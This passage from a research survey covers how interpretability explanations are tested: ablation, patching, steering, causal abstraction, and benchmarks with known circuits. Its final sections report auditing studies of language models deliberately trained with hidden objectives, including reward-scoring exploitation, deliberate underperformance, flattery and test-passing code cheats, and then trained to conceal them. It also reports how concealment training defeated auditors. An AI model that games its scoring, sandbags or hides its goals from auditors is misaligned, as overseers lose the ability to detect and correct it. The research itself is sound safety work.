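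Accuracy avoids this difficulty but can be misleading for rare concepts. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept was present in 0.1 per cent of inputs and the unit was on for 5 per cent. The two agreed on about 95 per cent of inputs, mostly because the concept was usually absent and the unit was usually off. But the concept was present in less than 2 per cent of the inputs where the unit was on, so the label could be bad however precisely a researcher estimated its accuracy.

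Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of possible labels instead of one. They create 100 new test sets by sampling from the original with replacement, and label the unit again on each. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A large set of labels indicates that the label depends on which inputs were in the sample.

The method has a proven lower limit on the probability that its set of concepts contains the right one. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the original list and matches the unit better than every other concept by some minimum margin, which researchers usually can't check. If the list lacks the right concept, the method may return the same wrong label every time. The guarantees also cover only the kind of data the test inputs came from, so Bolukbasi and colleagues couldn't have used them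 to predict that a label based on Quora questions would fail on Wikipedia.

### When a unit fires and what it does

Even a perfect score on all these tests would not show what the model does with the unit. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "fires on full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases.

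Huang and colleagues tested whether neuron labels could identify the neurons that matter for a task. They grouped neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, and replaced their activations with those from a different input. If neurons labelled "verbs" control tense, the swap should change the tense of the model's next verb. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant words. This suggests that the labels were a major reason for the weak results. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to produce the expected change, so neurons may have been the wrong unit to label.

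One response is to write labels for a unit's effects. Paulo and colleagues increased a latent's activation while the model wrote text, then measured whether a judge found a proposed description of the effect more likely given the result. Descriptions of SAE latents scored higher than descriptions of random latents or randomly assigned descriptions. These scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so latents whose firing was hard to predict tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe.

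## Testing explanations by changing the network's internals

A post in Anthropic's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how two latents can both fire on a prompt but feed into different later latents, so that only one affects the output. A language model was modestly better at predicting which latent would change the output when it was given these downstream connections. Intervening is a more direct way to find out which latents matter. Researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe what happens to its answer.

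### Four interventions on one prompt

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", it first gives every candidate token a score called a logit. Researchers often measure the difference between two logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 4.0 higher than the one for "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 55 times the probability of "Rome", since e⁴ ≈ 55.

To ablate a component, researchers run the prompt but replace the component's activation with something uninformative, such as zeros, its average activation over many prompts, or its activation on an input containing random noise or on a different prompt. If the lead of "Paris" drops from 4.0 to 1.0, the component probably mattered.

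Patching uses a second prompt chosen to have a different answer. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), researchers first run "The Colosseum is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run "The Eiffel Tower is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Rome", the component seems to carry information about where the landmark is. Researchers can also patch only the activation's value along a single direction.

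In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activation or hold a latent at a chosen value, without needing a second prompt. Adding a "Rome" direction might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually answers "How old are you?" by saying that it is an AI. In another Transformer Circuits Thread post, steering with one latent connected to role-playing as a child could move the model away from that answer.

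An interchange intervention makes the same swap as patching, but researchers first write down an algorithm the model might be using and work out what it predicts. Suppose they think the model finds the landmark's city and then uses the city to answer whatever the prompt asks. Swapping in the Colosseum's city should then change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from "Paris" to "Rome", and its answer about which language people speak nearby from "French" to "Italian". Swapping a unit that only promotes the word "Rome" would produce the first change but not the second. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

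These methods support different claims from the list of five given earlier.

| Intervention | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one unit | Used | Other parts may compensate or malfunction |
| Ablating everything except a circuit | Whole account | The score depends on what replaces the rest |
| Patching | Used | The unit's operation remains unknown |
| Steering | Used, but only weakly | The model may never produce such an activation itself |
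| Interchange intervention | Role | Other algorithms may predict the same answers |

### What a circuit's score depends on

When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, one common score for how much of the behaviour remains is

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is a measure of performance, such as the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one. The "empty" model is the one with every component ablated. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty model and 1 if it does as well as the full model.

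Suppose the full model's lead is 4.0, and researchers test the same circuit in the same model, on the same prompts, in two ways. When they replace activations with their averages, the empty model scores 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, so F = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. When they replace activations with zeros, the empty model scores −1.0 and the circuit 1.5, so F = 2.5/5.0 = 0.5.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders documented this problem in several published circuits. Zhang and Nanda had earlier made a similar but narrower comparison. The 2024 paper's main example was a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. The researchers who found the circuit reported that it recovered 87 per cent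 of the model's lead for the right name. That score is the circuit's lead divided by the model's, with no term for the empty model.

Miller and colleagues made several reasonable-looking changes to the procedure. Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. Taking replacement activations from a single other prompt, instead of an average, lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those specified in the circuit's description. Depending on the combination of changes, the score could exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero. The combination that best matched the original description of the circuit had a median score well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

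Averages also hid large differences between prompts. If a circuit scores 150 per cent on one prompt and 50 per cent on another, its average is a perfect 100 per cent even though it matches the model on neither. For the name circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations remove different information. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps that shared information and removes only what varies. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters,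 which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the computation, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zeroing.

They conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until researchers specify the ablation and the score. This also affects benchmarks that rank circuit-finding methods by how well they recover a supposedly correct circuit. Hu and colleagues (2026) and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extend this concern by warning about measurement choices.

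### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how several interventions can work together. It examines harm pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the user first announces a plan to do something harmful with the answer. Anthropic's researchers wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. Accuracy was 100 per cent without the statements and 48.1 per cent with them, about the same as guessing.

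They considered three explanations. The harmful statement might change which answer the model represents as correct. The model might retrieve the right answer and then reverse it in a late layer. Or something might stop it from retrieving the right answer at all.

To test the first, they used a latent that normally fires on correct answers. The latent fired less strongly overall when the prompt included a harmful statement, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. This suggests that the model usually still distinguishes the correct answer, if the latent means the same thing in both settings.

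The other two explanations make different predictions about attention. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at each earlier token. The better the query and key match, the more information the head brings forward from that earlier token. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain heads attend mostly to the correct option and bring its letter forward. If the model reversed its answer later, these heads should still attend mostly to the correct option under harm pressure. Instead, they often attended more to the wrong option, which ruled out a late reversal as the main cause.

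Queries and keys are sums of contributions from many latents, so researchers can calculate how much each pair of latents adds to or subtracts from the attention score. One query-side latent fires in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". It barely interacted with the "correct answer" latent, but its interaction with latents for harmful phrases was negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

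A made-up example shows how this could produce a wrong answer. Suppose the correct option normally has an attention score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. If the correct option looks more harmful, the new interaction might subtract 3 from its score and only 0.5 from the other's. The scores are then 0 and 0.5, so the head attends more to the wrong option.

When the researchers steered the "refuse and redirect" latent downwards, accuracy rose from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect. The narrower intervention is better evidence that the latent affects accuracy through attention, because turning it down everywhere could restore accuracy in some other way, such as by making the model less inclined to refuse in general.

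They also tried to use this mechanism to improve the model's accuracy. If the heads avoid whichever option looks more harmful, making the wrong option look more harmful should help. Steering the "harm detection" latent upwards on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but steering it downwards on the correct option didn't consistently help. The researchers suggest that several latents, spread over many layers, may detect harm, so suppressing one isn't enough.

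For these 129 questions, this is strong evidence that the model uses the "refuse and redirect" latent, and fairly good evidence for the latent's role. The evidence that the circuit is a complete explanation is weaker, because the latent also interacted with the part of the activations that the researchers' dictionary failed to reconstruct, in ways they haven't worked out. The post reports a random baseline for the interactions between latents but none for steering. Arbitrary damage would be unlikely to raise accuracy from near chance to 93 per cent, but other refusal latents might have worked as well as this one.

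The model's accuracy was close to chance, which fits the researchers' description of confused attention better than a consistent strategy of choosing the wrong option. The results therefore don't show that the model is deliberately withholding answers. The base model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. The later training may therefore have created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. The researchers saw similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice, but treated these as leads for further work. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole post as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

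### Abnormal activations and self-repair

An intervention can mislead by giving the model activations it would never produce. If a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 7, setting it to zero doesn't make it neutral, and later layers may respond in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. Replacing activations with averages, or with activations from similar prompts, usually keeps the model closer to its normal range. But an average of normal activations may still be one the model never produces.

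Steering carries the same risk, especially when researchers apply it strongly or everywhere in a text. O'Brien reports in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that steering Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also damaged their factual recall and reasoning. If steering a latent raises refusals, then, the latent may represent refusal, or the steering may disrupt the model more generally. Measuring unrelated abilities helps to tell these two possibilities apart, including when safety teams use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

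The rest of the model can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the lead of the right answer, while head B adds nothing as long as A is working. If B starts adding 1.8 when researchers remove A, the lead falls by only 0.2, and A looks almost irrelevant. Researchers can measure A's direct contribution by holding later components at their original activations while they remove A. But the fall of 0.2 is still a correct measure of how much the model as a whole depends on A.

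According to a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, so ablation results can't all be corrected by the same amount. A small ablation effect is particularly poor evidence that a component plays no part in a behaviour, which is a problem for anyone using ablation to argue that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism.

### Dormant pathways

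Patching a direction can create an effect that the direction doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations start as (1, 0, 1). The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference equally over the first two, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal. But neither of these units carries the signal to the output in a normal run, because the first is disconnected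 from the output and the second is dormant. The patch changed the output by activating the second unit with a difference that came from the first.

The same thing can happen in the MLPs of a language model. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched layer 8's MLP for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first in the name task. Patching this direction reduced the model's lead for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, whereas patching the MLP's entire activation increased the lead by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output, patching the rest reduced the lead by only 13.5 per cent.

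They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed this check. Patching it reduced the lead by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. With the direction's disconnected part removed, patching still reduced the lead by 127.5 per cent. Their criticism therefore applies to relying on the output alone, not to patching directions in general. They argue that the same phenomenon may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

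The five researchers who introduced the search method replied, with two others, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks arrange information. They also argue that the proposed check can reject good directions. In the copying network, for example, h₃ is the obvious carrier of the signal. They calculate that patching along h₃ gives an output of 5, but that removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8.

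This calculation isn't convincing because it leaves the remaining direction shorter than length one, and the patch therefore makes only part of the swap. With the direction restored to full length, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the copying network is too simple for this check to distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can make the two directions exchange roles.

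Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a large percentage fall in the lead can reflect a trivial change, such as the probability of the right name falling from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average lead is about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1, so a reduction of 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

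The two groups agree that this MLP does little to convey the order of the names, and both found a much better direction in the residual stream. Anyone testing an explanation should therefore compare the effect of a direction with the effect of the whole component. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to one pair of facts and then tested it on the same pair. Such a direction needs testing on facts that were not used to find it.

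### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions test whether a network and an algorithm respond to changes in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a mathematical theory of this relationship as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm abstracts a network if there is a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the matching change to the algorithm.

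Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs match or both don't, where a pair matches if its two objects are the same. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. One hand-built network represents the objects as numbers and has two neurons for each pair (a, b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). These neurons have equal activations only when a = b.

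For the pairs (3, 3) and (5, 2), the neurons' activations are (0, 0) and (3, 0). The numbers match in the first pair but not in the second, so the answer is "different". If researchers replace the second pair's activations with those for (4, 4), which are (0, 0), the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "same", and it does. The algorithm abstracts the network only if every such swap gives the predicted result.

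In trained networks, an algorithm's variables seldom correspond this neatly to groups of neurons. In one network that had learned the task, researchers found a match only after rotating the activation space. The usual way to find such a rotation is distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's after each swap. Rotations are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

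Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
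- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. No two inputs share an activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation and calculate any intermediate value the algorithm needs. Every output is reachable, so the map can also translate each swap into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. A perfect match can therefore result from the map's computation, and does not show which algorithm the network follows.

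The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used the name task, Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

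The results were similar for hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the match got much worse in the third layer of a small trained network, which would normally suggest that the variables are in earlier layers. But the match was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the map.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and say that, in a broad sense, such a network does implement every algorithm, because researchers can use the map to control it in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations, and for that the map has to be restricted to variables the system itself uses.

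Geiger and colleagues describe a child who can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If the child has a general notion of sameness, the same algorithm should work with arrows pointing up and down. A map that only fits the child's answers about shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. For neural networks, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and co-workers in which variables located with linear maps helped predict models' performance on altered versions of a task.

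An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. When they trained a non-linear map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. The map had apparently learned the particular names it was trained on, so its perfect score on them was little evidence of how the model handles names in general.

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps, partly because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Sun and Toneva also require that the maps never lengthen a vector, which prevents them from amplifying a weak signal into a strong one. These restrictions may cause researchers to miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable affecting its output this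 way. They expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

Even with a suitably restricted map, matching results under interventions don't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. Locating the variables requires a map that assigns each one its own separate part of the network. Linear maps can also perform some of the computation attributed to the network. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself got the right answer, so researchers also need to test them on random networks and unfamiliar inputs.

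## Tests on models whose workings or hidden goals are known

Most of the tests so far can't compare an explanation with the right answer, because nobody knows what an ordinary language model computes. To get around this, researchers build or train a model whose mechanism or hidden goal they know, then check whether a method finds it. This is the most direct test of an explanation, but a model made to contain a known answer may differ from an ordinary one in ways that make the answer easier or harder to find.

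### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each token separately, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate operations pick certain tokens and average their values, as an attention head does.

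Their main example calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". Given the tokens x, a, c, x, the program first marks each one, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

1. It represents the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists every value each operation could produce. For the marks, these are 0 and 1.
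3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each part comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and joins the parts together.
6. It converts the result into weight matrices.

In the compiled example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running share. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation, so anyone testing an interpretability method knows exactly what it should find.

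Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition. This makes them unusually easy to interpret. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover the original program from a compiled model's weights. The network reproduced the program exactly in more than 30 per cent of cases, and in more than 70 per cent it produced a program that behaved the same way. In roughly 40 per cent of cases, then, the recovered program behaved like the original but was not identical to it, which researchers can tell only because they know the original.

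### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits that looked more like ordinary ones. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the name task. To make each one, they trained a new transformer with three requirements:

- It must give the right answers.
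- Interchange interventions on components in the planned circuit must give the answers that the plan predicts.
- Patching a component outside the circuit must not change the answer.

They added the third requirement to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the planned circuit often affected the answer, so the plan did not describe the network accurately.

To check how realistic its networks are, InterpBench also trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks. It ran a circuit-finding method on each network, ablated everything the method rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as the method became stricter. Across five tasks, the ordinary networks' results had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the InterpBench networks and 0.57 with those of compiled networks.

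Even here, the known answer depends partly on the choice of ablation. Patching components outside the circuit, or replacing their activations with averages, had almost no effect, but zeroing them sometimes had a large effect. In the worst case, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output on 75 per cent of inputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

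### How much of the circuit each method finds

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tests five circuit-finding methods on 16 networks with known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing connections that hardly affect the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once, and EAP-IG averages several such estimates. Subnetwork probing trains a mask, over either connections or whole components, that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

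The table gives medians. AUROC measures how reliably a method ranks true connections above false ones. For the other two columns, each method could report no more connections than the true circuit has.

| Method | AUROC | True connections found | Reported connections that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 56% | 71% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 59% | 60% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 47% | 50% |
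| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 36% | 50% |

Even the best methods missed about two-fifths of the circuit despite an AUROC of 0.97. This is possible because true connections are rare. Suppose a network has 262 connections, 15 of which belong to the circuit, and a method ranks eight false connections first, followed by all 15 true ones. Each true connection outranks 239 of the 247 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.97. But the 15 top-ranked connections include only seven true ones, or 47 per cent of the circuit.

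Methods can miss more connections than they wrongly include, even without a fixed limit on circuit size. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed connections made up 75 per cent of EAP-IG's errors on InterpBench and 72 per cent of EAP's.

A circuit can also reproduce a model's behaviour well while missing some of its true connections. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the circuits from subnetwork probing on connections matched the full models' performance slightly better than EAP-IG's did, but contained fewer of the true connections. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, found a more extreme case in a network trained to follow a known circuit for the name task. Patching each connection in turn had an AUROC of only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. On GPT-2, the same method produced the circuits that best matched the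 model's behaviour on that task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects.

Known circuits also let researchers test the faithfulness scores they use to choose between explanations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the known circuits for ten InterpBench tasks by swapping some connections for others without changing the circuits' size. Their faithfulness score was based on how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They also measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's on separate prompts. When they patched in activations from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits got the better faithfulness score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending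 on the task.

Zeroing was much less reliable. On a task that swaps neighbouring items in a list, the worse circuit got the better score in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the worse circuit matched the model's answers less often than the other circuit did, by an average of 61 percentage points. The known circuits matched the models at least 97 per cent of the time, so the worse circuit was nearly always the altered one.

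This comparison is somewhat biased against zeroing, because the measure of how well a circuit matches the model also relies on patching, and InterpBench networks were trained to withstand patching but not zeroing. However, GPT-2 had no such training, and zeroing still led to the wrong choice in 53 per cent of pairs of altered circuits for its "greater than" task. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. Restoring selected original activations in 100 persistent cases reversed 96 of the wrong choices.

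### Artificial activations with known features

Each InterpBench network performs one task and has too few features to test SAEs usefully. Researchers instead generate activations directly from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues did this with features that occurred independently of each other, and most SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more structured test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

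For each activation, a program first decides which features are on. The intended frequencies range from 40 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and some features tend to occur together. About two-thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy. A feature like "golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be on together. The program then draws a strength c_i for each active feature and adds up the results:

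a = Σ c_i d_i + b

where d_i is the feature's direction and b is a constant. About 34 features are on at a time.

Whether a feature was "recovered" can be measured in two ways. One measure pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. Suppose a feature is present in 160 activations, and its latent fires on 80 of those and on 20 others. The latent's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is about 0.62. A latent could point in exactly the right direction and still have this score if it fired on the wrong activations.

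The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so a linear method could detect those features more accurately than the SAEs did. The probes had an advantage because their training specified which features to detect. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so there weren't enough for each feature to have its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

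Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures of recovery, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst, with an average similarity of 0.31 to 0.38, and TopK SAEs matched them best, at 0.64 to 0.83. The two groups used different settings and similarity measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK. Two studies can therefore rank SAE designs differently even when the true features are known.

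Researchers can also use known features to find faults in the measures. In his study of SAE benchmarks, Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true features. A sound measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on their data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the data satisfy the assumption SAEs rely on, that features are directions. This is plausible but not certain, because the artificial directions are close to random, whereas a trained network might arrange its features so that those occurring together interfere less. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, since real features may not all be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how they are related.

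### Language models with hidden behaviours

Auditing games use full-sized language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and co-workers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and co-workers, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

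A result from four teams is weak evidence of which tools helped, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or opposing AI regulation.

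The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The first taught the model to imitate evasive answers, and the second, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

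The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool configurations. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

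| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
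| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. For models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without an internal tool. For models given the stronger concealment training, KTO, internal tools reduced the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

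SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The active latents concerned regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are verbalizers (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words), and in 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts and no internals.

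A tool can also reveal evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use more of such evidence. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about how useful the tools were to this agent than about whether the tools' descriptions were true.

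### Whether planted behaviour resembles ordinary behaviour

A method that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting traces of how researchers planted it. Minder and co-workers found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small, interpretable part of its activations. An AI agent could identify the subject much better by comparing activations before and after the training than by prompting the model. An ordinary model's training changes many things at once, so a similar comparison would probably not isolate one behaviour as clearly.

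In AuditBench, success also depended on how the behaviours were planted. With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and with KTO. The best tool, which had the model continue plain text and used no internals, succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the first group, perhaps because these models had learned from documents that described the behaviour outright. Its advantage largely disappeared on the second group. The finding that outside tools beat internal ones may therefore not hold for behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

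Results from small networks give some support to the same concern. For most tasks, ACDC found the circuit at least as well in the compiled network as in the more natural InterpBench version. Planting can also make a circuit harder to find. EAP did much worse than ACDC in Gupta and colleagues' 2024 comparison, and they thought this might be because their training left unusually small gradients. In Tan and colleagues' later tests, EAP did nearly as well as ACDC. The two studies used different sets of networks and different ways of turning scores into circuits, so a method's failure on a planted circuit isn't conclusive either.

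Several results from artificial systems also appear in ordinary ones. SynthSAEBench reproduces two findings from language models, that probes outperform SAEs and that reconstruction is weakly linked to the quality of latents. Geng and colleagues found that selecting circuits by faithfulness score gives the wrong one in both InterpBench networks and ordinary language models. These similarities make it more likely that weaknesses found with planted answers are real, but they don't show that a method's success rate will carry over to ordinary models.

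Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best represents future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models. However, all 56 of their models had a behaviour deliberately added through narrow training. The Llama model they started from may also have had other problems, and an investigator who found one of those instead would have been marked wrong.

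## Benchmarks, and usefulness as a test of explanations

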